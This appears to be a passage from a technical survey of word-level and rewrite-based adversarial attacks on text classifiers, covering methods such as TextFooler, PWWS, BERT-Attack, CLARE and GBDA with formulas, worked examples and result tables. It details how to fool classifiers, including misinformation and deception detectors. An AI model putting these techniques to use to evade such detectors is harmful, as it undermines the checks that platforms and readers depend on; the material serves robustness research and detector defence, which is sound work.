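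Mrkšić and colleagues used 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs for a vocabulary of about 76,000 words, and the procedure took less than two minutes on a laptop. Afterwards, the neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". They also compared the vectors with people's similarity ratings for 999 pairs of words. The rank correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.58 for GloVe, and from 0.69 to 0.74 for Paragram, a set of vectors already trained on paraphrases. Adding only WordNet's antonyms raised the GloVe correlation to 0.52, more than the 0.46 reached by adding only the synonyms.

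Some of the new neighbours still aren't usable substitutes. "Afford" is a verb, and the neighbours of "British" after counter-fitting include "London" and "BBC". One reason is that counter-fitting pulls synonyms together and pushes antonyms apart without considering where each pair ends up relative to other words. *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017) points this out and introduces a successor to the method. Another reason is that each word has a single vector, so "dull" has the same neighbours in "a dull knife" and "a dull film". Attackers therefore add more tests before they accept a substitute.

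### The genetic algorithm

Alzantot and colleagues leave the choice of word largely to chance and rely on a population of altered texts to find good combinations. Their basic operation, a mutation, changes one word:

1. Pick a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours and skipping common articles and prepositions.
2. Fetch its eight nearest neighbours among counter-fitted GloVe vectors, and discard any at a Euclidean distance above 0.5.
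3. Use a language model to score how well each remaining candidate fits the surrounding words, and keep the best four.
4. Query the victim classifier with each of the four, and keep the one that gives the wrong label the highest probability.

The attack begins by mutating the original text 60 times, producing 60 texts with one change each. If the text with the highest score for the wrong label is misclassified, the search ends. Otherwise, the algorithm copies that text unchanged into the next generation and creates 59 children. For each child, it draws two parents with probability proportional to their scores for the wrong label. It then takes the word at each position from one parent or the other at random (crossover) and mutates the result. If no text has succeeded after 20 generations, the search stops.

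Crossover combines changes that arose separately in different members of the population. Suppose one parent reads "The film is a dull, slow muddle" and the other "The film is a muted, slow mess". Before mutation, their child has a one-in-four chance of inheriting both changes, "muted" and "muddle", and the same chance of inheriting neither. A poor child does little harm, because the attack always keeps the best text so far.

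To test whether using a population improved the attack, Alzantot and colleagues also applied mutations greedily to a single text. The greedy attack succeeded on 52% of IMDB reviews and changed 19% of the words on average, while the genetic algorithm succeeded on 97% and changed 14.7%. They cut the reviews to 100 words and allowed at most a fifth of the words in each to change.

They reported running times rather than query counts, and a successful attack on a review took 43.5 seconds on average. A rough upper limit on queries can be calculated from the settings. Each mutation needs up to four queries, so the first population takes up to 240 and each later generation up to 236. A search that runs to the end therefore takes at most nearly 5,000 queries.

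### PWWS: ranking words by saliency and probability drop

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) introduced PWWS, an attack that replaces words in a fixed order instead of choosing them at random. It picks the best substitute for every word, then decides which words to replace first.

The candidates for a word $w_i$ are its synonyms in WordNet. If the word is a named entity, such as a person or a place, there is one more candidate: the most frequent entity of the same type among those that never occur in texts with the true label. PWWS tries each candidate in the original text $x$ and keeps the one that lowers the probability of the true label $y$ most. With $x_i^*$ for the text containing that best substitute, the probability drop is

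$$\Delta P_i^* = P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid x_i^*)$$

The saliency of a word is the same measure as DeepWordBug's Replace-1 score, the drop in probability when an unknown-word marker replaces the word. Writing $\hat{x}_i$ for the text with the marker, the saliency is

$$S_i = P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid \hat{x}_i)$$

The score that sets the order is the product of the two, after a softmax has turned the saliencies into positive weights that add up to 1:

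$$H_i = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}} \cdot \Delta P_i^*$$

PWWS then makes the chosen replacements in descending order of $H_i$ until the label changes. It doesn't update the substitutes or their order after each replacement, so a substitute that worked well alone may work less well after other words have changed.

The softmax makes saliency less important than it appears in the formula. A word with saliency 0.32 gets only $e^{0.26} \approx 1.3$ times the weight of a word with saliency 0.06, although its saliency is more than five times as high. Even a saliency of 1 gets 2.7 times the weight of a saliency of 0. The probability drop therefore determines most of the order. Ren and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When they attacked a convolutional network (an older design that looks for short word patterns) on IMDB, they had to replace 14.4% of the words if they ordered them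 by saliency alone, but 3.8% if they used the full score. The full score also lowered the network's accuracy more, to 5.5% compared with 9.6% for saliency alone.

WordNet lists synonyms for every sense of a word, and PWWS doesn't check whether the sense fits. This can produce nonsense, as when a baseline attack that picks WordNet synonyms at random turned "a small love story" into "a belittled honey taradiddle". In the same review, PWWS changed only the reviewer's rating of 1/10, putting a 7 into it, and the classifier's prediction went from 83% negative to 90% positive. The 7 probably came from the named-entity rule, since other attacks on that review also replaced numbers such as 3 and 8 with 7.

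Many later experiments run PWWS from a software library instead of the original code. TextAttack's version leaves out the named-entity rule because applying it requires the full dataset and its true labels. "PWWS" results from TextAttack therefore cover only substitutions with WordNet synonyms.

### TextFooler: ranking words by deletion

TextFooler, from Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, settles the order of the words before it looks at any substitutes. It deletes each word in turn and measures the effect. Let $F_Y(X)$ be the probability of the true label $Y$ for text $X$, and $X_{\setminus w_i}$ the text without word $w_i$. If the label stays the same after the deletion, the importance of the word is the drop in probability:

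$$I_{w_i} = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i})$$

If the deletion changes the label to $\bar{Y}$, the importance also includes the rise in the probability of that new label:

$$I_{w_i} = \big(F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i})\big) + \big(F_{\bar{Y}}(X_{\setminus w_i}) - F_{\bar{Y}}(X)\big)$$

With two labels, the rise equals the drop, so the second formula doubles the score. This doesn't change the ranking, because a deletion that flips the label always causes a larger drop than one that doesn't. With more labels, the second formula can change the ranking. Suppose a classifier gives a news item a 90% probability of being Sport. Deleting one word lowers that to 45%, still ahead of the other three topics, so that word's importance is 0.45. Deleting another word lowers Sport only to 48% but raises Business from 5% to 50%, so its importance is $0.42 + 0.45 = 0.87$. The second word ranks higher even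 though deleting it lowered the probability of Sport less.

TextFooler drops stop words such as "the" and "when" from the ranking. For each remaining word, it finds up to 50 candidates whose counter-fitted vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original word's vector. It keeps a candidate only if it is the same part of speech as the word it replaces and the resulting sentence is similar enough to the earlier version, as measured by Google's Universal Sentence Encoder. Jin and colleagues call the minimum sentence similarity $\epsilon$ but don't give its value.

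TextFooler queries the victim classifier with each remaining candidate. If none flips the label, it keeps the one that most lowers the probability of the true label, if any does, and moves on to the next word. If several flip the label, it chooses the one with the highest sentence similarity, even when another would make the classifier more confident in a wrong label.

Jin and colleagues tested how much each decision contributed, using BERT. Accuracy under attack on AG-News was 80.8% when they replaced randomly chosen words, compared with 12.5% when they replaced the same share of words in ranked order. Removing the sentence filter made the attack easier, cutting accuracy on a set of single-sentence film reviews from 11.5% to 6.2% and the average number of queries from 166 to 131. It also led to worse substitutes, such as "diction" for "expressive" in a review that called computer-animated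 faces "very expressive".

### A worked attack

Take an invented example. A classifier rates "The film is a dull, slow mess" as negative with a probability of 0.92. TextFooler deletes each word and queries the classifier again:

| Deleted word | Probability of negative | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| mess | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| dull | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| slow | 0.86 | 0.06 |

Suppose deleting "film" changes nothing. The remaining words are stop words. No deletion flips the label, so the first formula applies to each one, and the attack starts with "mess".

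The nearest neighbours of "mess" might include "messy", "shambles" and "muddle". "Messy" is an adjective, so the part-of-speech filter removes it. "Shambles" leaves the probability of a negative label at 0.88, but "muddle" lowers it to 0.66, the lowest of any candidate. The label is still negative, so TextFooler keeps "muddle" and continues with "dull". Replacing "dull" with "muted" lowers the probability to 0.46. The classifier now labels the review positive, with a probability of 0.54, and the search stops before reaching "slow".

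"The film is a muted, slow muddle" is still an unfavourable review. If five candidates passed the filters for each of the two words, the attack took 18 queries: one for the original text, seven for the deletions and ten for the candidates. The log-odds of negative against positive fell from 2.44 to 0.66 and then to −0.16, just past the decision boundary, where the attack stopped.

### Thresholds in the paper and in the toolkit

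Results reported for TextFooler often come from the version in TextAttack, which differs from the published description in several ways. It requires a word similarity of only 0.5, rather than the paper's 0.7, because its developers found that the released TextFooler code used 0.5. It also allows nouns and verbs to replace each other.

The threshold for sentences has a stranger history. The library's developers concluded that TextFooler was supposed to require an angular similarity of at least 0.5, where the angular similarity of two vectors at an angle $\theta$ is $1 - \theta/\pi$. The original code left out the division by $\pi$, so in practice it required $1 - \theta \geq 0.5$. To reproduce this behaviour, TextAttack uses a threshold of

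$$1 - \frac{0.5}{\pi} \approx 0.841$$

The slip made the attack stricter, because the code accepted angles only up to 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees, instead of the intended 90 degrees.

TextAttack applies the sentence test to a window of 15 words and skips it for shorter texts, such as the seven-word review above and many of the sentences in SST-2. For longer texts, it compares each new version with the previous version, not the original. The pseudocode of Jin and colleagues does the same, although their prose describes a comparison with the source text. A series of replacements can therefore each pass the test while the text drifts far from the original. A separate dispute over whether these constraints are strict enough led to a stricter variant called TF-adjusted.

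### How well the early attacks worked

The original papers reported these results on IMDB reviews. The success rates for PWWS and TextFooler were calculated from the published accuracies before and after the attack.

| Attack | Victim classifier | Success rate | Words changed | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | recurrent network | 97% | 14.7% | – |
| PWWS | recurrent network | 98% | 3.4% | – |
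| TextFooler | recurrent network | 99.7% | 5.1% | 666 |
| TextFooler | BERT | 85% | 6.1% | 1,134 |

Only Jin and colleagues counted queries. Their attack needed roughly two to eight per word of text. Against BERT, it took 166 queries for a short film review and 4,403 for an article from a fake-news dataset, where articles averaged 885 words.

Classifiers' predictions of news topic were harder to change than their predictions of sentiment. PWWS reduced a convolutional network's accuracy on AG-News from 90.6% to 56.7%, a success rate of only 37%, and replaced 17% of the words. TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy there from 94.2% to 12.5%, but changed 22% of the words. On the fake-news dataset, Jin and colleagues found it easy to make the classifier label real articles as fake, but much harder to make it label fake articles as real, which is the error a propagandist would want. The spam experiments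 with misspelt words had the same lopsided result.

These figures can't be used to rank the attacks, because the victim models, text lengths and constraints differed. TextFooler's published success rates are higher than the genetic algorithm's, but the genetic search method succeeds more often when both have to satisfy the same constraints. Results also depend on the software version. When Morris and colleagues attacked a recurrent network on IMDB with a faster version of the genetic algorithm that had a stricter language-model test, success fell from the published 97% to 73%, and the share of words changed fell from 14.7% to 4%. Against BERT, this version succeeded on 47% of reviews. TextFooler's success rate against BERT rose from the published 85% to 100% in their tests, although they tried only 100 reviews.

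Jin and colleagues also tested whether altered texts that fooled one classifier would fool another, and most did not. BERT correctly labelled 88% of the altered IMDB reviews that had fooled the recurrent network, and the recurrent network correctly labelled 85% of those that had fooled BERT. If the altered reviews were simply strange English, more of them would probably have fooled both classifiers. The search seems to find weaknesses specific to the classifier it attacks, so whatever is unusual about an altered text may show up mainly in that classifier's hidden representations.

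### GAversary: the genetic algorithm in 2026

*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* returned to genetic search with an attack called GAversary. It stores each altered text as a list of positions and replacement words. This makes crossover simple, since the child has a 50% chance of inheriting each replacement from its parents. Each member of the first generation receives five mutations instead of one. A text's fitness is the gap between the classifier's scores for the true label and the wrong one, and the search tries to close this gap.

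GAversary's main novelty is how it finds substitutes. Alzantot and colleagues look for neighbours of the word they want to replace. GAversary instead hides that word, uses up to four words on each side to estimate a vector for the gap, and takes the words whose counter-fitted vectors are nearest to the estimate. It then keeps the candidate that changes the prediction most. It does not check part of speech or sentence similarity. The paper gives a population size of 60 in the text but 20 in the table of parameters.

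Its developers compared it with two other attacks. BAE gets substitutes from a language model, and A2T ranks words by their gradients. The table shows the percentage accuracy under attack for two of the three victim classifiers. MR is a collection of single-sentence film reviews.

| Victim and dataset | No attack | A2T | BAE | GAversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, MR | 76.8 | 44.3 | 27.6 | 5.8 |
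| BERT, MR | 84.2 | 59.8 | 36.5 | 19.5 |
| Convolutional network, AG-News | 91.6 | 82.2 | 73.9 | 56.9 |
| BERT, AG-News | 95.1 | 82.9 | 81.6 | 73.2 |

GAversary was the most effective of the three in every case, including against a recurrent network, but it changed the most words. On MR with BERT, it changed 20.7% of the words and used an average of 133 queries, compared with 13.7% and 63 for BAE.

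TextFooler, which the comparison leaves out, is older than GAversary but seems to be stronger, so a newer attack isn't necessarily a harder test for a classifier or a detector. GAversary's accuracies correspond to success rates of 77% on MR and 23% on AG-News against BERT. Using the BERT models supplied with TextAttack, Morris and colleagues measured 89% and 80% for TextFooler, with 18.7% and 23.5% of the words changed. The two setups may differ in details, but that probably can't explain so large a gap, because they gave similar success rates for BAE (57% and 62% on MR, 14% and 17% on AG-News).

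Choosing substitutes by context can also change a sentence's meaning or break its grammar. In one headline, GAversary changed "Congress" to "Senate", which reads naturally but names a different body. All three attacks tended to replace names, for instance "Melbourne" with another Australian city, because names of the same kind appear in similar contexts. GAversary even changed "over the screen" to "over per screen", although its rules exclude words as common as "the".

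### BeamAttack: a wider search

TextFooler chooses one substitute for each word and never revises it. If the change that looks best at first turns out to be a poor choice, the attack can make more changes than necessary or fail. BeamAttack, which Fazla and colleagues extended from an earlier attack of the same name, applies the kind of beam search used in HotFlip to whole words. At each step, it tries $b$ options for the next word in each of its $k$ best texts, so with $k = 2$ and $b = 6$ it tests twelve texts. The options include deleting the word and leaving it unchanged, which avoids unnecessary changes.

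BeamAttack keeps searching after it finds an altered text that flips the label. Once it has a set number of such texts, it returns the one most similar to the original according to BLEURT, a learned measure of how close two texts are in meaning.

Besides masking one word at a time, Fazla and colleagues ranked words with LIME. This method makes many altered copies of a text, queries the classifier on all of them, and fits a simple linear model to estimate how much each word contributes. Against BERT and similar models, LIME gave better results on two of the five tasks but needed far more queries, even with the number of copies reduced from 5,000 to 500.

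They tested the attack on five tasks related to misinformation. One of the victims was a version of RoBERTa (a successor to BERT) whose training had included attacked texts. The success rates in per cent were:

| Task | Recurrent network | BERT | RoBERTa, trained on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased news | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Propaganda | 97 | 98 | 97 |
| Fact-checking | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Rumours | 100 | 80 | 87 |
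| COVID-19 claims | 99 | 98 | 100 |

The average is 97%, slightly below the "over 99%" stated in the paper's abstract. DeepWordBug, which misspells important words, succeeded on between 17% and 46% of texts against the same RoBERTa model. Training on attacked texts therefore gave little protection against a search method that the training had not covered. However, BeamAttack used about twice as many queries as a genetic algorithm on rumours with BERT.

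Human judges rated BeamAttack much less favorably. In a shared competition, they examined a sample of its altered texts, all from the fact-checking task and nearly all aimed at RoBERTa, and judged that only 7% kept their original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. The automatic similarity score for that task and victim had averaged 0.84 out of 1, BeamAttack's best result for meaning against RoBERTa. Fazla and colleagues suspect that deletions produced much of the nonsense. They attribute the changes of meaning to BeamAttack's use of a language model, rather than a thesaurus or counter-fitted vectors, to find substitutes. The model predicts a hidden word from its context, which an antonym often fits as well as a synonym does.

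## Substitutes proposed by language models and by gradients

Synonyms from WordNet or word vectors can have the wrong sense for the sentence. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives the example of "The restaurant service was poor", where an attack may replace "poor" with "broke". Garg and Ramakrishnan argue that an attacker should choose substitutes that fit the context, such as "terrible" in this case. TextFooler's filters let many bad substitutes through. In one example from *BAE*, it turned "This film offers many delights and surprises" into "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises".

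BAE and BERT-Attack, both from 2020, get their substitutes from a masked language model, which is trained to predict hidden words from the words around them. BERT is itself a masked language model, so an attacker can use one copy of it to find words that fool a classifier built from another.

### How a masked language model ranks candidates

The model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability based on how well it fits the hidden position, without access to the original word. Garg and Ramakrishnan illustrate the danger with the sentence "the food was good". If BAE hides "good", BERT may suggest "bad", which fits the grammar and context equally well but reverses the sentiment.

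BAE therefore filters the suggestions. It takes the 50 most probable tokens and discards any that are a different part of speech from the original word or that bring the sentence's similarity to the original below 0.8, as measured by the Universal Sentence Encoder. The part-of-speech test doesn't stop "bad" from replacing "good", because both are adjectives. Fazla and colleagues suggest a similar restriction for BeamAttack, which also takes substitutes from a language model. It would probably improve the grammar but would also let opposites through.

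*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) leaves the word being replaced visible to the language model. When "cat" is hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" fits the remaining words just as well. With the full sentence as input, the model's prediction at that position also depends on "cat", so the suggestions tend to be closer in meaning. This also takes less computation, because one pass over the text gives candidates for every position, while hiding words requires a separate pass for each. However, BERT-Attack makes that pass before it changes any words, so the candidates for later words don't reflect earlier replacements.

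BERT-Attack leaves the original word visible to the language model, but Li, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the candidates can still be antonyms or unrelated words. For sentiment tasks, the attack uses a dictionary to remove known antonyms, but it has no such check for other tasks. The printed examples vary in quality. Changing "story" to "plot" made a classifier label a hostile film review positive, and few readers would object to the substitution. In another review, "I highly recommend it" became the unnatural "I inordinately recommend it".

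BERT-Attack handles rare words separately because BERT predicts tokens, and a rare word consists of several. The attack takes the $K$ best predictions for each token and forms every combination, so a word of three tokens with $K = 50$ has $50^3 = 125{,}000$ combinations. It keeps the $K$ with the lowest perplexity, a measure that falls as a language model assigns a text higher probability. When Li, Ma and colleagues skipped rare words instead, BERT's accuracy under attack on Yelp was 7.1%, compared with 5.1% for the full attack.

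### Does BERT-Attack beat TextFooler?

BERT-Attack searches much as TextFooler does, but ranks the words by masking each one instead of deleting it. The table compares the two attacks on BERT, whose accuracy without an attack was between 91% and 98%.

| Dataset | Attack | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | TextFooler | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| IMDB | BERT-Attack | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 |
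| AG-News | TextFooler | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| AG-News | BERT-Attack | 10.6% | 15.4% | 213 |
| Fake news | TextFooler | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
| Fake news | BERT-Attack | 15.5% | 1.1% | 1,558 |

BERT-Attack's better results in every row were obtained under different constraints from TextFooler's. *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Nguyen and Luu, 2022) applied the same limits to both attacks. Each could try at most 50 candidates per word, had to keep the text's similarity to the original at 0.84 or above, and could change at most 30% of the words in news items and 10% in reviews. TextFooler, the older attack, was then stronger on AG-News, where it reduced BERT's accuracy to 27.9%, compared with 39.0% for BERT-Attack. BERT-Attack was stronger on IMDB and Yelp. The same pattern held for RoBERTa and XLNet. The limits also made news items much harder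 to attack. In the original experiments, BERT-Attack's altered news items had an average similarity of only 0.63, so many of them would have failed the stricter test.

People labelled 85% of BERT-Attack's altered IMDB reviews correctly, compared with 91% of the originals. Their accuracy fell further, from 90% to 70%, on MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

### Inserting and merging words

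An attacker can also add words. BAE opens a gap to the left or right of an important word and lets BERT fill it. Garg and Ramakrishnan tested replacement and insertion separately, then let the attack choose one of them at each position, and finally had it do both. BERT's accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Attack | Yelp | IMDB | MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0 | 85.0 | 85.3 |
| TextFooler | 27.0 | 32.0 | 30.7 |
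| BAE, replace only | 31.0 | 46.0 | 44.1 |
| BAE, insert only | 25.0 | 31.0 | 32.1 |
| BAE, replace or insert | 16.0 | 22.0 | 20.3 |
| BAE, replace and insert | 12.0 | 16.0 | 19.2 |

Insertion makes the attack much more effective. For 24% of the sentences in MR, the collection of single-sentence film reviews, replacement alone failed but the version that could either replace or insert words succeeded. In one odd result, "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises", BAE added two words of praise, and the classifier's label changed from positive to negative.

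With replacement alone, BAE was weaker than TextFooler against BERT but stronger against a recurrent network on three of four sentiment datasets. Garg and Ramakrishnan suspect that BERT's suggestions barely change the hidden representations of a classifier that started out as the same BERT. If they are right, these substitutes may also be harder for a detector to find in those representations. The evidence for their explanation is thin. Switching the language model in CLARE, a later attack, from BERT to a small version of RoBERTa raised the success rate against a BERT classifier only from 78.4% to 79.1%, although the share of words changed fell from 8.3% to 6.1%.

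Insertion also exposes a weakness in the similarity test. Because insertion keeps every original word, the sentence encoder gives the altered text a high score. Combining replacement with insertion produced higher similarity scores than replacement alone, but human readers rated the texts as less natural and identified the original sentiment less often.

CLARE, from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, has three operations. Besides replacing and inserting words, it can merge two neighbouring words by hiding both behind one gap and filling it with a single word, as when "New York" becomes "York". At each position, a candidate $z$ has to pass two tests:

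$$p_{\text{MLM}}(z \mid \tilde{x}) > k, \qquad \text{sim}(x, \tilde{x}_z) > \ell$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the text with the gap and $\tilde{x}_z$ is the text with $z$ in it. The first test requires the language model to give $z$ a probability above $k$, and the second requires the new text to be similar enough to the original $x$. Of the candidates that pass, CLARE picks the one that gives the true label the lowest probability. It finds the best operation for every position in advance, then applies them in order of strength until the label changes. On AG-News with BERT, the results were:

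| Attack | Success rate | Words changed | Perplexity | Added grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 56.1% | 23.3% | 331 | 1.43 |
| BERT-Attack | 63.4% | 7.9% | 91 | 0.25 |
| CLARE | 79.1% | 6.1% | 86 | 0.17 |

The original news items had a perplexity of 63, so TextFooler raised perplexity far more than the other two attacks did. However, requiring fluent substitutes lowers an attack's success rate. Without the test on $p_{\text{MLM}}$, CLARE's success rate rose to 95.7% and the perplexity of its texts to 163. A fluent substitute can also make a statement false, as when CLARE changed "live television" to "cable television" in a news item about a phone network.

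### GBDA: gradient descent on a whole text

BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE all make one change at a time. An attacker who can compute gradients might prefer to adjust every word at once, as image attackers do with pixels, but words don't vary continuously. In *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) introduce the gradient-based distributional attack (GBDA), which adjusts the probabilities of words instead.

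For a text of $n$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$, the attack keeps a table $\Theta$ with one row per position and one column per vocabulary token. A softmax turns row $i$ into $\pi_i$, the probability of each token at that position. At the start, the original token's entry in each row is 12 or 15 and all the others are 0. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, roughly the size of BERT's, this gives the original token a probability of 84% or 99%, respectively. A 43-token news item needs a table of about 1.3 million numbers.

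The classifier expects an embedding at each position, so GBDA gives it a weighted mixture:

$$e(\pi_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{V} (\pi_i)_j \, e(j)$$

A position that is 90% "dull" and 10% "muted" gets a vector nine-tenths of which comes from "dull". An ordinary mixture like this would let the attack settle on a point between words that fools the classifier but corresponds to no text. GBDA therefore adds random noise before the softmax, a technique called Gumbel-softmax:

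$$(\tilde{\pi}_i)_j = \frac{\exp\big((\Theta_{i,j} + g_{i,j})/T\big)}{\sum_{v}\exp\big((\Theta_{i,v} + g_{i,v})/T\big)}$$

The $g_{i,j}$ are random draws from a distribution chosen so that picking the token with the highest noisy score is the same as sampling from $\pi_i$. At a low temperature $T$, almost all the weight falls on one token, so the classifier receives something close to a real word. As long as $T$ is above zero, the output changes smoothly with $\Theta$, so the attack can compute a gradient.

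The loss has three terms, averaged over the random draws:

$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\tilde{\pi}) + \lambda_{\text{lm}}\,\text{NLL}(\tilde{\pi}) + \lambda_{\text{sim}}\,\rho(x,\tilde{\pi})\big]$$

The second term penalises text that a language model finds improbable. The third penalises loss of meaning. It is 1 minus BERTScore, which matches each original token with the most similar token in the altered text, using vectors that depend on context, and gives rare tokens more weight. The first term is the attack itself. With $s_k$ for the classifier's score for label $k$ and $y$ for the true label,

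$$\ell = \max\Big(s_y - \max_{k \neq y} s_k + \kappa,\; 0\Big)$$

This term reaches zero only when a wrong label's logit exceeds the true label's by at least $\kappa$, which Guo and colleagues set to 3, 5 or 10. With two labels, a gap of 5 gives the wrong label a probability of 99.3%. The optimisation target is therefore well past the decision boundary, while TextFooler and BERT-Attack stop as soon as they cross it.

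After 100 steps of gradient descent, GBDA draws a token for each position from $\pi_i$, checks whether the resulting text fools the classifier, and tries again if it doesn't, up to 100 times. It sets no minimum similarity or fluency for these samples, so a text can score badly on either if that lowered the total loss during optimisation. The tokenizer occasionally splits the finished text into different tokens from the ones the attack chose. For example, "jui" and "cy" join to make "juicy", which the tokenizer may split into "juic" and "y". This affects about 2% of tokens, and the published results allow for it.

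GBDA cut BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5% on AG-News and from 93.0% to 3.0% on IMDB. It can also attack a classifier whose gradients are unavailable. Guo and colleagues optimised $\Theta$ against a classifier built on GPT-2, then sampled up to 1,000 texts and tried them on BERT until one worked. This lowered BERT's accuracy on AG-News to 8.8% with an average of 107 queries, using only the predicted labels. TextFooler's altered texts rarely fooled a second classifier, but that test allowed only one attempt per text.

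Without the fluency term, the altered version of a news item about Turkey's talks with the European Union contained "Thecom Commission" and "accessrage negotiations". With it, the item read smoothly but had Barcelona negotiating with the "eurozone Union", and the classifier was 100% confident that it was business news. Another example changed "There is no assigned value" for a pesticide limit to "There is varying assigned value". This turns a denial into an affirmation, so the classifier may have been right to change its answer.

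GBDA can only replace tokens one for one. *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (2022) adapted GBDA's relaxation to produce misspellings by optimising the subwords that make up a word, with extra terms in the objective for visual resemblance and length.

### Moving towards the decision boundary

Meng and Wattenhofer (2020), in *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, also use the classifier's parameters, but they take their candidates from WordNet. Each round has four steps:

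1. Find the word whose removal lowers the true label's probability most.
2. Compute the text's feature vector $v$ and the nearest point $b$ on the decision boundary, using DeepFool, an algorithm from image attacks.
3. For each synonym $m$, compute the new feature vector $v^m$ and measure how far it has moved towards $b$: $(v^m - v)\cdot\frac{b - v}{\|b - v\|}$.
4. Keep the synonym with the largest value, or leave the word alone if every value is negative.

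After each replacement, the attack starts again from the new text, updating the boundary point and the ranking of words, until the label changes. In one negative film review, it replaced "boredom" with "ennui", "save" with "preserve" and "unfortunately" with "regrettably". The distance to the boundary fell from 0.80 to 0.56, then 0.25, then −0.14, where a negative number means the vector has crossed the boundary. Over the same steps, the probability of the true label fell from 84% to 77%, 63% and 43%.

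These distances are close to 0.48 times the log-odds at every step, as expected for a linear classification layer with two labels. On IMDB, the synonym that moves furthest towards the boundary is therefore also the one that lowers the probability most. The geometry makes a difference only with more than two labels, because the nearest boundary point then directs the attack towards one particular wrong label. Against a recurrent network, the attack succeeded on 99% of IMDB reviews, compared with 84% for PWWS, but the advantage probably comes from repeating the ranking after each change, which PWWS doesn't do.

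The rule in step 3 ignores any sideways movement of the feature vector, so the attack is no less likely to choose a synonym that moves the text into an unusual region of feature space. Stopping at the first changed label also does not guarantee that the text ends up close to the boundary. In another review, replacing "great" with "smashing" reduced the distance from 1.56 to 0.01, and replacing "definitely" with "unquestionably" then reduced it to −0.79, where the classifier was 84% confident in the wrong label.

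Meng and Wattenhofer tested only convolutional and recurrent networks with fixed word vectors, and left BERT for future work. An attacker who sees only labels can't compute a point on the decision boundary and has to estimate the boundary's position with queries. According to *PivotAttack* (2026), this wastes queries and damages the text. Its attack starts from the original text and looks for a small group of words that together keep the prediction stable, then changes those words.

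### Attacks written by large language models

A large language model can rewrite a whole sentence at once, so an attack doesn't need to find a substitute for each word. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) describes earlier attempts as unsuccessful and claims the first improvement over existing attacks. It uses the BODEGA benchmark, as Fazla and colleagues did. Its method prompts a model to rephrase the text, then splits the rephrasing into separate edits, which helps preserve the meaning. Large modern classifiers were not necessarily more robust to it than small ones.

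*Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (2026) uses two language-model agents, one of which rewrites the text. A separate check rejects rewrites that change the meaning or don't read coherently, and the victim classifier returns only whether the attack worked. After a failure, the second agent examines what went wrong and revises the first agent's instructions. The attack is limited to ten queries per text, whereas BERT-Attack used an average of 454 on IMDB reviews. Word-level attacks use many of their queries to find out which words matter, while this attack can test a complete new version with each query.

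*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) gave three language models a similar task. Each model had up to ten attempts to paraphrase a statement so that a classifier, which judged whether statements were truthful or deceptive, would reverse its verdict. Each new prompt included the earlier attempts and the classifier's feedback. The models also rewrote statements without trying to fool the classifier. Detector research needs this kind of control, since a rewritten text may look unusual simply because a language model wrote it.

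*From Insight to Exploit* (2025) uses several cooperating models to attack a large language model that classifies text from instructions, without any training on the task. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a smaller paraphrasing model to write attacks directly, using reinforcement learning with a reward that encourages the model to satisfy the constraints.

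Rewriting changes far more of the text than swapping words does. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), which attacked language models that review scientific papers, measured the change as the number of inserted, deleted and substituted characters divided by the average length of the original and altered texts. This was 8% for TextFooler, 14% for BERT-Attack and over 130% for an attack that rewrites sentences in a different style. The style attack's similarity score was 0.86, compared with at least 0.98 for the other two.

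### The families compared

| Family | What the attacker sees | Source of candidates | Search | Typical trace in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspellings (DeepWordBug, TextBugger, Charmer) | probabilities or scores | edits to letters | most important words or positions first | odd fragments and unknown words |
| Gradient-guided misspellings (HotFlip) | gradients | edits to letters | beam search | odd fragments and unknown words |
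| Synonyms (PWWS, TextFooler, genetic algorithm) | probabilities | WordNet or word vectors | ranked words, or a population of texts | words that are rare or wrong in context |
| Masked language models (BERT-Attack, BAE, CLARE) | probabilities | predictions for each position | most important words or strongest edits first | fluent words that may change the facts |
| Gradient search (GBDA) | gradients, or labels when transferring | the whole vocabulary | gradient descent, then sampling | changed names and facts; broken words if the fluency term is weak |
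| Geometry-inspired | parameters | WordNet | greedy steps towards the boundary | words that are wrong in context |
| Large language models | often labels alone | whole rewritten texts | repeated attempts with feedback | new wording throughout |

A fluent substitute can still be detected. Zhu and colleagues' detector uses a network trained to spot words that a masked language model has substituted for the originals, and BERT-Attack and BAE get their substitutes from the same kind of model. A full rewrite gives such a network less evidence, because the words around each word are new as well.

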